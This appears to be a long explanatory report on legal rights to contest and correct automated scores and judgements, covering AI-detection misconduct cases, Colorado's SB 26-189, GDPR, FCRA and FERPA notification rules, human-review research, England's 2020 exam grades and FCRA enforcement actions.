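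The judge annulled the finding and the refusal of the appeal, cancelled the workshop, and ordered Adelphi to expunge the violation from Newby's academic record. A FERPA hearing would probably have achieved less. The order doesn't mention the zero for the essay. Newby had also asked for his tuition fees back, and the judge denied every request that the order did not address.

The judge did not decide whether Newby had used AI or whether Turnitin's detector was reliable. If Adelphi had weighed the other detectors' results, allowed an adviser and sent the appeal to someone else, it might have reached the same finding without having to expunge it. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a university with different rules could defend itself differently. LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that private schools in California must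 also follow a fair procedure, and advises having someone who wasn't involved in the first decision hear the appeal.

Few students could do what Newby did. He cleared his name 14 months after the accusation, and Newsday reported that his family spent six figures on legal costs.

### The Adjudicator's decisions in England and Wales

Students in England and Wales can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for higher education, after their university has rejected their appeal. In July 2025 the OIA published six case summaries under the title *AI and academic misconduct*. Five concern students accused of using AI.

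| Student | University's penalty | OIA's decision | What happened to the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic student with notes and plans for the essay | Zero, with any reassessment capped at a pass | Upheld the complaint | The university reconsidered and found no misconduct |
| International student who had used Grammarly | Zero and a resubmission | Upheld the complaint | The university was to offer a new decision |
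| International student who had looked up synonyms on Google | Retake of the module and a 10% cut to the degree mark | Partly upheld the complaint | The university was to decide again |
| Postgraduate whose essay had false references | Failed module, with resit marks capped | Settled | The university offered a new decision and the student accepted |
| Student who admitted using AI in a dissertation | Zero | Rejected the complaint | The finding and the zero stood |

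In the first case, the detector had already flagged another of the student's essays, and the university had accepted that the student wrote it. The OIA was satisfied that the panel had not relied on the detector alone, because the panel had also compared the essay with the student's other work. But the panel hadn't shared all of that work with the student or properly considered the student's planning notes. The second student saw none of the evidence before a viva, an oral exam on the coursework.

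In the third case, the panel wrongly recorded that the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase. The transcript of the viva contained only the remark about Google. The OIA also criticised the university for not considering whether Turnitin might be less reliable for people writing in a second language. Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, cites this as a failure to heed a substantial body of research. Newer tests have found less of this bias than the early ones did, but the panel hadn't looked into the question. However, the OIA thought it was reasonable to find that the student had colluded with a tutor.

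None of the published recommendations was to delete a record. The OIA sent cases back to the university, whose new panel could reach the same conclusion for better reasons. In the settled case, for example, the false references were real evidence of AI use, but the OIA was concerned that the university hadn't explained why it rejected the student's drafts and the correct sources.

The OIA's approach to proof is more favourable to students than Adelphi's was. Its *Casework note* puts the burden on the university to prove misconduct on the balance of probability. Universities should share detector reports before any meeting and give students a chance to explain how they worked. The OIA chose the six summaries for their lessons, so they can't show how often accused students succeed. It described its AI cases in 2025 as "a small but growing number" in *Sharing learning from complaints*, and it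 suspects that students with light penalties seldom complain.

In the sixth case, an MBA student ran a marker's feedback through a detector, which indicated that AI had written part of it. The student wanted the dissertation reconsidered. The university replied that detectors were not conclusive, and the OIA agreed that the marker's own account deserved more weight. The OIA treated the rest of the complaint as a challenge to the marker's academic judgement, which its rules don't let it consider.

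## Correcting a judgement rather than a fact

The MBA student's complaint about a marker failed because the OIA's rules don't let it reconsider academic judgement. In the United States, students can't use a FERPA hearing to raise a grade that the school recorded correctly, and the FCRA's accuracy standard suits debts better than forecasts. A machine evaluation may use facts that anyone can check, but the evaluation itself is usually an opinion or a prediction. Colorado's 2026 law, written specifically for decisions that involve software, also lets people correct facts but not judgements.

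### Two applicants with the same score

Suppose an employer in Denver uses a program that scores applicants from 0 to 5 and interviews everyone who gets at least 3. The formula is:

score = 2S + 2R + C

S is the share of the required skills on the résumé, and C is the share of the person's career spent in the employer's industry. R measures how recently the person worked. It starts at 1 and falls by 0.25 for each year since the last job, reaching 0 after four years.

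Ana left her last job a year ago, but the program misread the date and counted three years. Bea left hers five years ago to care for her father, and the program has all her details right. She thinks the formula gives too much weight to recent work and too little to skills, and that 3S + R + C would be fairer.

| | Ana | Bea |
|---|---|---|
| Skills (S) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Recent work (R) | 0.25, but should be 0.75 | 0 |
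| Industry (C) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Score the employer saw | 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 2.5 | 2.0 + 0 + 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Score she thinks she should have | 1.6 + 1.5 + 0.4 = 3.5 | 3.0 + 0 + 0.5 = 3.5 |

Ana can prove with a payslip that the date is wrong, and correcting it changes nobody else's score. Bea has no document that shows which weights are right, and new weights would change every applicant's score.

Some mistakes are harder to classify. Ana's résumé might mention Django, a tool for Python programmers, and the program might conclude that she doesn't know Python. That conclusion is an inference, but it is as easy to check as a date.

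### Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189

The Colorado General Assembly passed a broader law on artificial intelligence in 2024 but replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* before the earlier law took effect. The Senate passed the final version of the bill 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the legislature's page on it, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The governor signed the bill on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions from 1 January 2027.

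The Act covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans and several other matters if software "materially influences" them. This means the software's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, even if a person makes the decision. An employer must give notice before using the software, but a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting somebody, it must describe the decision and the software's part in it in plain language. It must also explain the person's rights and how to find out the product's name, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data used. The employer may withhold trade secrets if it tells the applicant it is doing so.

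A rejected applicant can then ask how to obtain her personal data and correct anything "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate". But the Act does not require an employer to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", and does not define these terms. It does give the applicant a chance to have a person reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Ana can therefore have her date corrected, while Bea can only ask for reconsideration. The Python mistake might count as correctable. The Act's definition of the software it covers lists predictions, recommendations, classifications, rankings and scores as possible outputs, but of these the exclusion mentions only predictions and scores. Ana could argue that the program misclassified her and that classifications can still be corrected. The employer would probably reply that the classification is an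 opinion.

Schools that FERPA covers have an easier path because they can use their existing procedures for student records, along with any complaint or appeal process, if families have a reasonable way to request a correction and, where applicable, reconsideration. An ordinary essay mark may not count as a decision about access to education, but a decision about a scholarship would. Reconsideration matters more for a disputed judgement, because the records procedure doesn't cover judgements.

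Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's duties. Until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks it can be fixed, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. For the 2026–27 budget year, the legislature gave his department $46,190 for this work, which it assumed would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### How the rules treat a score

The attorney general's department published draft rules in August 2026, revised them in October and adopted a final version on 19 November. According to Staney (2026) in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, if an employer looks at a person's score before or during a decision, the state presumes under the final rules that the score influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence about the person who decided, such as what else they considered and whether they had the authority to disagree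 with the score.

An employer might therefore owe Ana an explanation even if its recruiter says he formed his own view. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, had objected to a version of the presumption in the October draft. Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that it would apply even to a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the software. The criticism is fair because agreement doesn't prove influence, but an applicant can't show how a recruiter reached his decision, while the employer can keep notes.

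The October draft also treated the final score as personal data that an employer must hand over on request, although the applicant couldn't correct it. Crenshaw wanted employers to disclose only the categories of data behind a score, because people could use the scores to work out a model's logic. This was possible with the Denver formula, since three applicants who knew their own values for S, R and C could usually solve for the three weights together. A model with hundreds of features and rounded scores would be much harder to reconstruct, so the risk depends on the product.

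### An exam script in Ireland

After failing a professional exam, trainee accountant Peter Nowak asked the institute that ran it for all his personal data, but it refused to give him his exam script. In *Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), case C-434/16, the EU Court of Justice ruled that both a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data. The court reasoned that personal data includes opinions if they are about the person.

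Nowak's right to see the comments did not give him a right to change his marks. The court said that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. An exam records what a candidate knew on the day, so a wrong answer is still an accurate record, and the candidate can't use the right of rectification to correct it afterwards. But the data would be inaccurate if the examiners had mixed up two scripts or lost some pages, or if the comments didn't properly record the examiner's assessment.

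By this reasoning, Ana's score is a good candidate for rectification in Europe, because a score based on the wrong date can't serve its purpose of assessing her. Bea's is not obviously inaccurate. The European data protection authorities discussed a similar case in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions. A surgery's computer places a patient in the group most likely to get heart disease, and he never gets it. The authorities wrote that the profile is not necessarily wrong, since it was only a claim that he was more likely to fall ill. He can still add a statement to the profile, for example one based on a better model.

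In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford argued that this protection was too weak. They proposed that anyone who draws high-risk inferences about people should have to justify their choice of data and show that the inference is relevant and the method reliable. People could then challenge an unreasonable inference. Bea could use such a right to demand evidence that a career break predicts poor work.

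### Why laws exclude judgements

One reason for the exclusion is that assessors need to be free to give honest judgements that disappoint people. A lecturer who had to defend every mark to the student who received it might stop giving low ones. This reason applies less well to a program, which isn't deterred by complaints, but it still applies to the employer's own preferences. Bea can't prove the Denver employer wrong if it simply likes people with recent experience, but if it says that recent experience predicts success, she can dispute that claim because it can be tested.

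Excluding judgements also prevents endless disputes, since everyone with a low score has a motive to object. But a program can recalculate a score in moments, while a lecturer can't re-mark an essay that quickly. Rerunning the program with the correct date would settle Ana's dispute, but rerunning it for Bea would only return 2.5 again.

To test the weights, the maker needs to know how people like Bea performed. Suppose the model gave 200 employees with long career breaks an even chance of doing well in their first year, and 140 of them did well. If the model were right, about 100 would have done well, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 14, so the model underrated the group. If there were only ten such employees and seven did well, the evidence would be weak, because seven or more would do well about 17% of the time even if the model were right.

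An employer that interviews only people who score 3 or more will hire few people with lower scores, like Bea, and the few it hires may have unusual strengths that persuaded a recruiter to make an exception. Computed scores are easier to test than human opinions, but testing them requires many people's records, which a single applicant doesn't have, though the score's maker may.

Trade secrets are a reason to limit what applicants see, but a weaker reason to forbid testing, because an auditor can change one input at a time and report the results without publishing the formula.

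### What counts as human review

Colorado offers Bea review by a person instead of a correction. Under the Act, the reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". The reviewer must also understand the software's intended use, its limitations and the main factors behind the result.

The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require, where feasible, a reviewer who neither made the original decision nor worked under the person who did. The reviewer could not use decision-making software and would have to reply within 45 days with specific reasons. With the 30 days allowed for the first explanation, the answer could come 75 days after the rejection, even if Bea asks for a review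 at once. The draft would also require employers to suspend the decision in the meantime where possible.

In its examples, what the reviewer examines depends on what they think went wrong. In one, a landlord's software counts rental violations that the tenant had been cleared of. The software has no record that she was cleared, so rerunning it would not help, and the reviewer must read the tenant's evidence. In another, the tenant's data are all correct and her record is spotless, so the reviewer suspects a malfunction and examines the software. In a third, a shop refuses a customer a credit card because her credit score is below its threshold. The software worked as expected, so the reviewer can confirm the refusal without looking at the underlying evidence.

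Bea's employer would compare her case to the credit card. Bea would point to another part of the draft, which says a reviewer should consider extra evidence if the software used the wrong factors or the circumstances were unusual. The department revised the draft before adopting final rules, so these details are a guide to its thinking but don't bind employers.

Cost may matter as much. The draft presumed that review was commercially reasonable when someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing. For a lost interview, an employer could argue that review was not reasonable, given the employer's size and the cost and value of the review. If 24 rejected applicants for one vacancy each asked for a review that took an hour, the employer would spend three working days on them. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill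 argues that people also need to know the grounds for a decision to object usefully.

### Review rights elsewhere

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to human intervention only in solely automated decisions, so a company could remove that right by having a person approve whatever the software produces. To prevent this, the European authorities' guidelines require that oversight be more than a token gesture and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the result.

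California's privacy rules have a similar limit, and another that affects applicants directly. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a business must offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. But it need not offer either if it uses the software only to assess an applicant's ability to perform when hiring or admitting people, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Ana and Bea might therefore get no human review in California, although the state's privacy law separately gives people a right to correct their data.

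People who already have a job in California have more protection. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one bill on automated management in October 2025, then signed a later version, SB 947, in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *California bans AI-only firing decisions with No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), which summarises press reports, employers can't rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. If they rely primarily on software, a person must corroborate the result with other information, such as personnel files or a manager's evaluation. Employers must also give the worker written notice and the name of a human contact. These provisions give rejected applicants no claim.

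The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review of decisions that software made or supported, and the company must reply within two weeks. If a decision infringed the worker's rights, the company must rectify it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation, and must change or stop using the system if necessary to prevent a repeat. These duties apply to the decision, so a company can't escape them by calling a rating an opinion. However, the duty to rectify or compensate doesn't cover a decision that was a poor judgement but infringed no rights.

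### Whether reviewers overrule software

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 résumés with help from AI of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one, because they made less effort. Improving a hiring tool may therefore weaken the human check on its remaining mistakes.

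Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose between candidates with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. The résumés were of comparable quality, so participants had little reason to reject the advice. A recruiter who saw a clearly better candidate might reject it more often.

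Evidence from real work is more encouraging. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who screened calls about possible child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. They had also heard or read the allegations, so they had evidence besides the score.

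Overruling software doesn't always improve decisions, however. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li examined 15 companies that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner. Length of service is only one measure of a good hire, but the result is a reason not to judge the quality of review by the number of overrides.

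In all four studies, people saw a score while making the original decision. A reviewer hearing Bea's appeal has a different task, because Bea has given a reason to doubt the score. That reason might make the reviewer more attentive, or the existing rejection might make the reviewer more reluctant to change the decision.

### England's exam grades in 2020

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, then used a statistical model to prevent grade inflation. For larger classes, the model predicted a spread of grades mainly from the school's results in earlier years, adjusted for the pupils' previous attainment. It then assigned those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. If it predicted two A grades in a class of 20, the pupil ranked third could not get one,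 however good her work was. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades.

On 13 August, when pupils received their A-level results, the model had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades. Appeals had to go through the school and were limited to narrow grounds, such as wrong data or evidence that the school had changed so much that its past results were a poor guide. A pupil could not appeal on the ground that she deserved a better grade than the model gave her. A pupil in Ana's position in the Denver example could therefore appeal, but one in Bea's position could not.

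Pupils protested, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual replaced the calculated grades with teachers' grades, except where the calculated grade was higher. The share of A-level entries with an A or A* rose from about 28% to about 38%. Thousands of people who had no realistic chance of winning an individual appeal got their grades changed because they objected together to the method. The reversal did not establish which grades had been right, and the teachers' grades were probably too generous on average.

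Article 22 of the GDPR was little help to pupils. According to the UK's data protection regulator, Ofqual's position was that the model did not make automated decisions, because teachers and exam board staff were involved. The teachers had supplied the rankings but could not change the result.

That same month, Norway's data protection authority took a bolder view of a similar system. The International Baccalaureate Organization, which runs an international school qualification, had also used schools' past results to help set grades after cancelling its exams. The authority gave notice that it intended to order the organisation to correct the grades, arguing that a grade should reflect the pupil's own work and that one calculated partly from other pupils' results was unfair and inaccurate. The notice was preliminary, but under its reasoning people could use the right of rectification to contest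 a judgement. Bea could say that her zero for recent work reflects what happened to other people with career breaks. Applied literally, though, the same objection would apply to almost every statistical prediction about a person, including the heart disease profile that the European authorities had been willing to accept.

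## Getting a correction to everyone who holds the old result

Suppose Maya, a product manager, applies for similar jobs at a bank in January 2025, a retailer in May 2026 and an airline in March 2027. All three buy scores from the same maker, whose software recorded her last job as product assistant. Each employer sees a score of 2.5 out of 5 and rejects her. On 1 April 2027 the maker corrects the job title and her score rises to 4, but the three employers still have the old score.

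### Notice under the FCRA

Even if the score is a consumer report, Section 1681i of the U.S. Code requires the maker to notify past recipients only if the person asks and names them. The requirement covers employers that received a report containing the deleted item in the previous two years. For lenders, landlords and other recipients, the limit is six months. Maya can therefore have the maker notify the retailer and the airline, but it's too late for the bank.

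Maya can get the employers' names from her file, and the letter with the result of her dispute must mention her right to have them notified. The agency can't charge for telling an employer that it has deleted something. If she had lost the dispute and added a statement to her file, she could have had the statement sent to the same employers. Under section 1681j of the U.S. Code, the agency may charge for sending it if she asks more than 30 days after learning the result, but no more than the employer would pay for a report.

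These rules suit a false debt better than a score. The duty to notify applies when an agency deletes an item, but the section elsewhere distinguishes deleting from modifying, so the maker could argue that it only modified Maya's job title. She could reply that replacing the title deleted the old one. The maker could also argue that the employers' reports never contained the mistake, because they showed the 2.5 but not the title. That argument would fail if the 2.5 itself counted as the deleted item. Even if Maya won on both points, the maker would only have to tell the employers that it had deleted an item. It wouldn't have to send them the 4, although she could forward her own copy of the revised report.

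When an agency changes or deletes an entry, it must also tell the furnisher that supplied it. The nationwide credit agencies must run an automated system through which a lender can report its own mistakes to all of them. A lender answering a dispute at Equifax can use it to correct the same entry at Experian and TransUnion, but the system wouldn't carry a correction from one maker of hiring scores to another.

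### Notice under the GDPR

In Europe, recipients should get the correction even if the person doesn't ask. Article 19 of the GDPR requires a controller that corrects personal data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The article sets no time limit, so the bank should hear about Maya's correction too. British law includes the same article word for word (*Notification obligation regarding rectification or erasure of personal data*).

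If the person asks, the controller must also tell them who the recipients are. In January 2019 an Austrian, whom the EU Court of Justice calls RW, asked the country's postal company who had received his data. The company replied that it offered data to trading partners for marketing. After he sued, it listed the kinds of recipients, including advertisers, charities and political parties, but didn't name them. Four years after his request, the court ruled in *RW v Österreichische Post AG* (2023) that he was entitled to the names, unless the company couldn't identify the recipients or could show that his request was manifestly unfounded or excessive. The judges reasoned that people need to know who has their data in order to use their other rights, such as the right to rectification.

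Under European law, recipients can also learn of a dispute before anyone decides who is right. A person who disputes the accuracy of data can have the controller restrict its use while checking whether it is accurate, and Article 19 requires the controller to tell recipients about the restriction too. If Maya disputed her job title in March 2027, the airline could learn of the dispute while the job was still open. Under the FCRA, the airline would hear nothing from the maker until the reinvestigation was over.

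But Article 19 only requires a controller to notify those to whom it disclosed the data. If the maker keeps one profile of Maya for its own purposes and sends scores based on it to all three employers, they are all recipients. If it holds a separate account for each employer and acts only on that employer's instructions, each employer is the controller of its own copy. If the airline corrected its copy, it would not have to contact the bank or the retailer, because it never sent them anything. Maya would have to ask each employer herself.

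The source of the data can also undo a correction. A Belgian telephone subscriber asked Proximus, which publishes directories, to remove his contact details, and it did. Then his phone company, Telenet, sent Proximus a routine update that didn't mark the details as confidential, and Proximus's system automatically listed him again. The Belgian data protection authority fined Proximus €20,000. According to the court's press release, *The controller of personal data is required to take reasonable steps* (2022), a controller in this position must inform both the company that supplied the data and the companies that received it from the controller. The case concerned a withdrawal of consent, not an inaccuracy, but the court relied partly on the GDPR's general obligations. The same problem could affect Maya if the wrong title came from an outside profile that the maker regularly copied.

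### Notice under FERPA

FERPA's regulations don't require a school to tell anyone but the family about a correction. The rules in the eCFR's *What Are the Procedures for Amending Education Records?* don't cover schools that received the earlier version, so a university that already has the community college's finding of dishonesty may never learn that it was removed. If a student loses the challenge and adds a statement to the record, the school doesn't have to send that statement to earlier recipients either.

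Another part of the regulations helps the student find out who received the old result. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires schools to log who has requested or received information from a student's records, and why, and to keep the log for as long as the records. The student can inspect the log, but it may be incomplete. George Washington University's *Documenting FERPA Disclosures* notes that the regulation doesn't expressly require the recipient's contact details. A college also doesn't have to log disclosures that the student agreed to in writing, according to *Recordkeeping Requirements*, a policy of Athens Tech, a technical college in Georgia. Someone who authorised transcripts to five universities might find none of those universities in the log, although they would probably remember where they had applied.

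FERPA doesn't stop the college from sending the university a corrected record. The student has to ask for this, and the college may refuse.

The table shows who would hear about Maya's correction under each set of rules. FERPA doesn't cover employers, so its row assumes a college sent the 2.5 to three universities on the same dates.

| Rules | January 2025 (bank) | May 2026 (retailer) | March 2027 (airline) |
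|---|---|---|---|
| FCRA, if the score is a consumer report and the correction counts as a deletion | No notice, because more than two years have passed | Notice if Maya names the retailer | Notice if Maya names the airline |
| GDPR, if the maker is a controller that sent all three scores | Notice, unless impossible or disproportionate | Notice, unless impossible or disproportionate | Notice, unless impossible or disproportionate |
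| FERPA, for three universities | No notice required | No notice required | No notice required |

### Credentials that an issuer can revoke

Recipients could also check for corrections themselves. Suppose a testing company gives Maya a digital certificate with her score. The company adds a digital signature, which it calculates from the certificate's contents with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the company issued the certificate and that nobody has altered it since. But if the company later finds that the score was wrong, the old certificate will still pass the check.

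A status list deals with this problem. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) describes one design, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that sets technical standards for the web, adopted in May 2025. Each certificate contains the web address of a list and a position in it, such as 94,567. The list is a string of at least 131,072 zeros and ones. To revoke the certificate, the issuer changes the digit at that position from 0 to 1. An employer's software downloads the list, checks that its signature is valid, and reads that digit.

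Because the software downloads the whole list, the issuer can't tell whose certificate the employer is checking. If each certificate had its own web address, a college could see where its graduates were applying for jobs. The list also compresses to a few hundred bytes if the issuer has revoked only a few certificates.

An issuer can revoke a certificate permanently, or suspend it and restore it later, which would suit a score under dispute. It can also signal that an updated version is available, but this leaves the old certificate valid. If Maya's certificate showed 2.5, the company would need to revoke it and issue a new one showing 4.

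Nobody notifies the airline of this. If it checked the certificate in March and the company revoked it in April, the airline would find out only by checking again. Its software may also use a saved copy of the list or one the applicant supplied, and either could be out of date. An employer that sees the revocation may not know the reason. Longley and colleagues note that an issuer might revoke a certificate because someone had compromised its signing key, even though the degree behind the certificate was still valid. An employer might suspect Maya of fraud when her score had gone up. The issuer can attach an explanation, but a detailed one reveals more about the person to anyone who can read the list.

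Repeated checks have a drawback too, because they let an employer that rejected Maya keep watching her certificate's status. Longley and colleagues suggest that issuers could replace certificates every few months and give each new one a different position. That would stop the watching, but employers would see revocations so often that they would no longer take one as a sign of a mistake.

American learning and employment records, which are shareable digital records of a person's courses, skills and jobs, could use such a list. However, W3C's standard makes status information optional, so a record can have a valid signature but no means of revocation. W3C's adoption of the design also doesn't show that American colleges and employers use it. And revocation only helps with records that people choose to share, and few applicants would share a finding of dishonesty or a score of 2.5.

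### The Houston teachers' scores

Telling employers that a score was wrong is most useful if whoever produced it can calculate the right one. Houston's school district said it couldn't recalculate scores for one teacher at a time.

From the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test scores had grown, and it could dismiss teachers for low ratings (Education Week (2017)). The software company SAS calculated the growth scores with a program called EVAAS, which compared the growth of a teacher's pupils with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five bands. If the standard error was 3, growth 6 points below average gave a result of −2.00, in the second-lowest band, and growth 6.03 points below average gave −2.01, in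 the lowest.

The district told teachers that if it changed the information for one of them, it would have to pay to rerun the analysis for the entire district, and this could change everyone else's results. As a simplified example, suppose a program scores three teachers by comparing their pupils' growth with the average for the three. If the pupils' scores grew by 2, 5 and 8 points, the average is 5 and the teachers score −3, 0 and +3. If the 2 was a mistake and should have been 8, the average becomes 7 and the teachers score +1, −2 and +1. The second teacher falls from 0 to −2, though her pupils' scores haven't changed. Among thousands of teachers the shift would usually be tiny, but it could still move someone into a lower band.

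Nine teachers and their union sued the district over the scores in 2014. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith criticised the scores' "house-of-cards fragility". Because each teacher's score depended on the others, a teacher could check hers only with the data behind all of them. SAS kept its program secret even from the district, which did not audit the scores. The teachers' expert had more access to the code than any teacher would, but still couldn't reproduce the scores.

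Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, which made retesting impossible, and the appeals court ruled that this denied them a fair hearing. Smith thought the teachers had an even stronger argument, because a drug test detects a physical substance by a widely accepted method, while experts disagreed about whether EVAAS measured good teaching.

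The district argued that the Constitution didn't entitle teachers to SAS's trade secrets. Smith agreed that SAS could keep them secret, but said the district would then have to give up the policy. The district also argued that the score was only one factor in a dismissal. Smith found it hard to believe that a hearing officer would disregard the score, since the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

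Smith allowed this claim to go ahead but made no final ruling against the district. He rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were an irrational way to judge teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The teachers could therefore insist on a way to check the calculation, but not on a better measure.

The district said it had ended its contract with SAS in 2016. In a later settlement, it agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs and not to dismiss teachers because of such scores as long as the teachers couldn't independently test them (*Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the American Federation of Teachers). As the union describes it, the settlement did not require anyone to recalculate the old scores.

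Maya couldn't use the Houston teachers' due process argument. The constitutional right to due process limits what public bodies can do, and the teachers had that right because their contracts gave them a protected interest in their jobs. Maya was applying to private companies for jobs she had never held.

### Recalculating one applicant's score

If Maya's score works like Eightfold's Match Score, it is easier to correct than a Houston teacher's score because it doesn't depend on other people's scores. The maker would need to run the model once for each of the three jobs, and the new scores might differ from each other if the jobs do.

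The ranking would change, however. Suppose the airline had 100 applicants, and the correction moved Maya from 70th place to 12th. The 58 people who had been from 12th to 69th would each drop one place. If the airline had interviewed the top 12, one of them got an interview that should have been hers. While the job is open, the airline can interview her as well, with little trouble for anyone. Once it has hired someone, it could give Maya a job only by creating another one or by taking the job away from a person who did nothing wrong. The notice rules in the FCRA and Article 19 don't require it to do either, or to reconsider her at all.

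The maker may also have updated its model since January 2025, so a new score for the bank's job might differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to the job title. To show what the bank should have seen, the maker would have to run the old version of the model on the corrected profile, and the notice rules don't require it to keep old versions.

The old mistake may also remain in the data used to train later models. According to the complaint in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc*, the past applications in Eightfold's training data contain the candidates' details as the software extracted them at the time. If the maker of the software that profiled Maya did the same, it might keep three examples of a product assistant whom employers had rejected, even after correcting her profile. Three examples among tens of millions would make almost no difference. But if the software had misread the same title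 for thousands of people, later models could learn from rejections that the mistake had caused. Notifying the employers wouldn't fix that. The maker would have to correct or remove the old examples and retrain the model.

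## How the rules have been enforced

Suppose the maker corrects Maya's job title but ignores her request to tell the airline. If her score is a consumer report under the FCRA, she can complain to a federal agency or sue. A student whose college ignores a FERPA request can complain to the US Department of Education but can't sue under that law.

### Public cases under the FCRA

The CFPB and the FTC both enforce the FCRA against credit bureaus and background-check companies. The table lists four of their main cases since 2020. All four ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the companies had broken the law.

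| Company | Year | What the agency found or alleged | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthFinder and Instant Checkmate, sellers of background reports | 2023 | Misled people about whether somebody had a criminal record, and acted as consumer reporting agencies without following the accuracy rule | $5.8 million |
| TransUnion and its tenant-screening subsidiary | 2023 | Listed one eviction case several times, reported cases without saying that a court had dismissed them, and included sealed records | $15 million |
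| Equifax | 2025 | Deferred to furnishers in disputes, let deleted debts return and sold wrong scores | $15 million |
| RentGrow, a tenant-screening company | 2026 | Listed the same case more than once and dismissed some disputes as "invalid" | $2.25 million |

The TruthFinder case bears most directly on who has to obey the FCRA. The companies ran people-search services, which often present themselves as outside the Act. According to the FTC, they took on the duties of a consumer reporting agency by marketing their reports for screening employees and tenants. A maker of hiring scores also sells its product for screening workers, though it can still argue that the employer produces the score.

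RentGrow's conduct shows why someone needs to check that companies honor a right to have corrections passed on. The FTC alleged that the company told some people who had won their disputes that it had informed the property manager of the result, when it had actually told the manager that nothing had changed. It also used old addresses and middle names from a LexisNexis service to match people to criminal and eviction records. It didn't disclose that source to people who asked, so someone with a stranger's conviction on their report could not have found the wrong address that put it there.

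Most of these findings concern facts that an investigator can check against a court file. The exception is the fault that changed Equifax's credit scores in 2022. In *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, the CFPB treated the sale of those scores as an unfair practice under a different law, the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010. That law covers consumer financial products, so the finding does little to help an applicant with a miscalculated hiring score.

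New York State made Equifax pay another $725,000 over the same fault, which had lowered the scores of more than 75,000 New Yorkers, according to *Credit Reporting* (2026), the law firm Goodwin's review of the previous year.

### The Experian suit and the dropped cases

The CFPB sued Experian on 7 January 2025, two weeks before the change of president. It alleges that Experian failed to tell furnishers about disputes in more than 2 million cases and missed the deadline for reinvestigation more than 100,000 times, as Goodwin reports. Experian denies breaking the law. In January 2026 the judge struck out some of Experian's defences, and the two sides are still gathering evidence, according to the CFPB.

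The CFPB kept its case against Experian, which is unusual. In the first five months under Acting Director Russell Vought, the bureau dismissed six lawsuits that included credit-reporting claims, all in a way that bars it from bringing the same claims again. One was against TransUnion. Another accused Acima, a company that finances purchases through leases, of supplying inaccurate data on millions of people, according to Kuehn and colleagues.

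According to the news organisation ProPublica, the bureau had approved a second action against TransUnion in July 2024, similar to the one against Equifax, but never brought it. The bureau later ended an agreement meant to fix TransUnion's delays in placing and lifting credit freezes, which stop new lenders from seeing a person's file.

The CFPB can also examine companies without suing them, but only the larger ones in the consumer reporting market. In August 2025 it proposed raising the threshold from $7 million to $41 million in annual receipts from consumer reporting, and estimated that at least six companies would still be subject to examination. Even if courts decided that makers of hiring scores were consumer reporting agencies, the CFPB might never examine many of them.

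### Complaints to the CFPB

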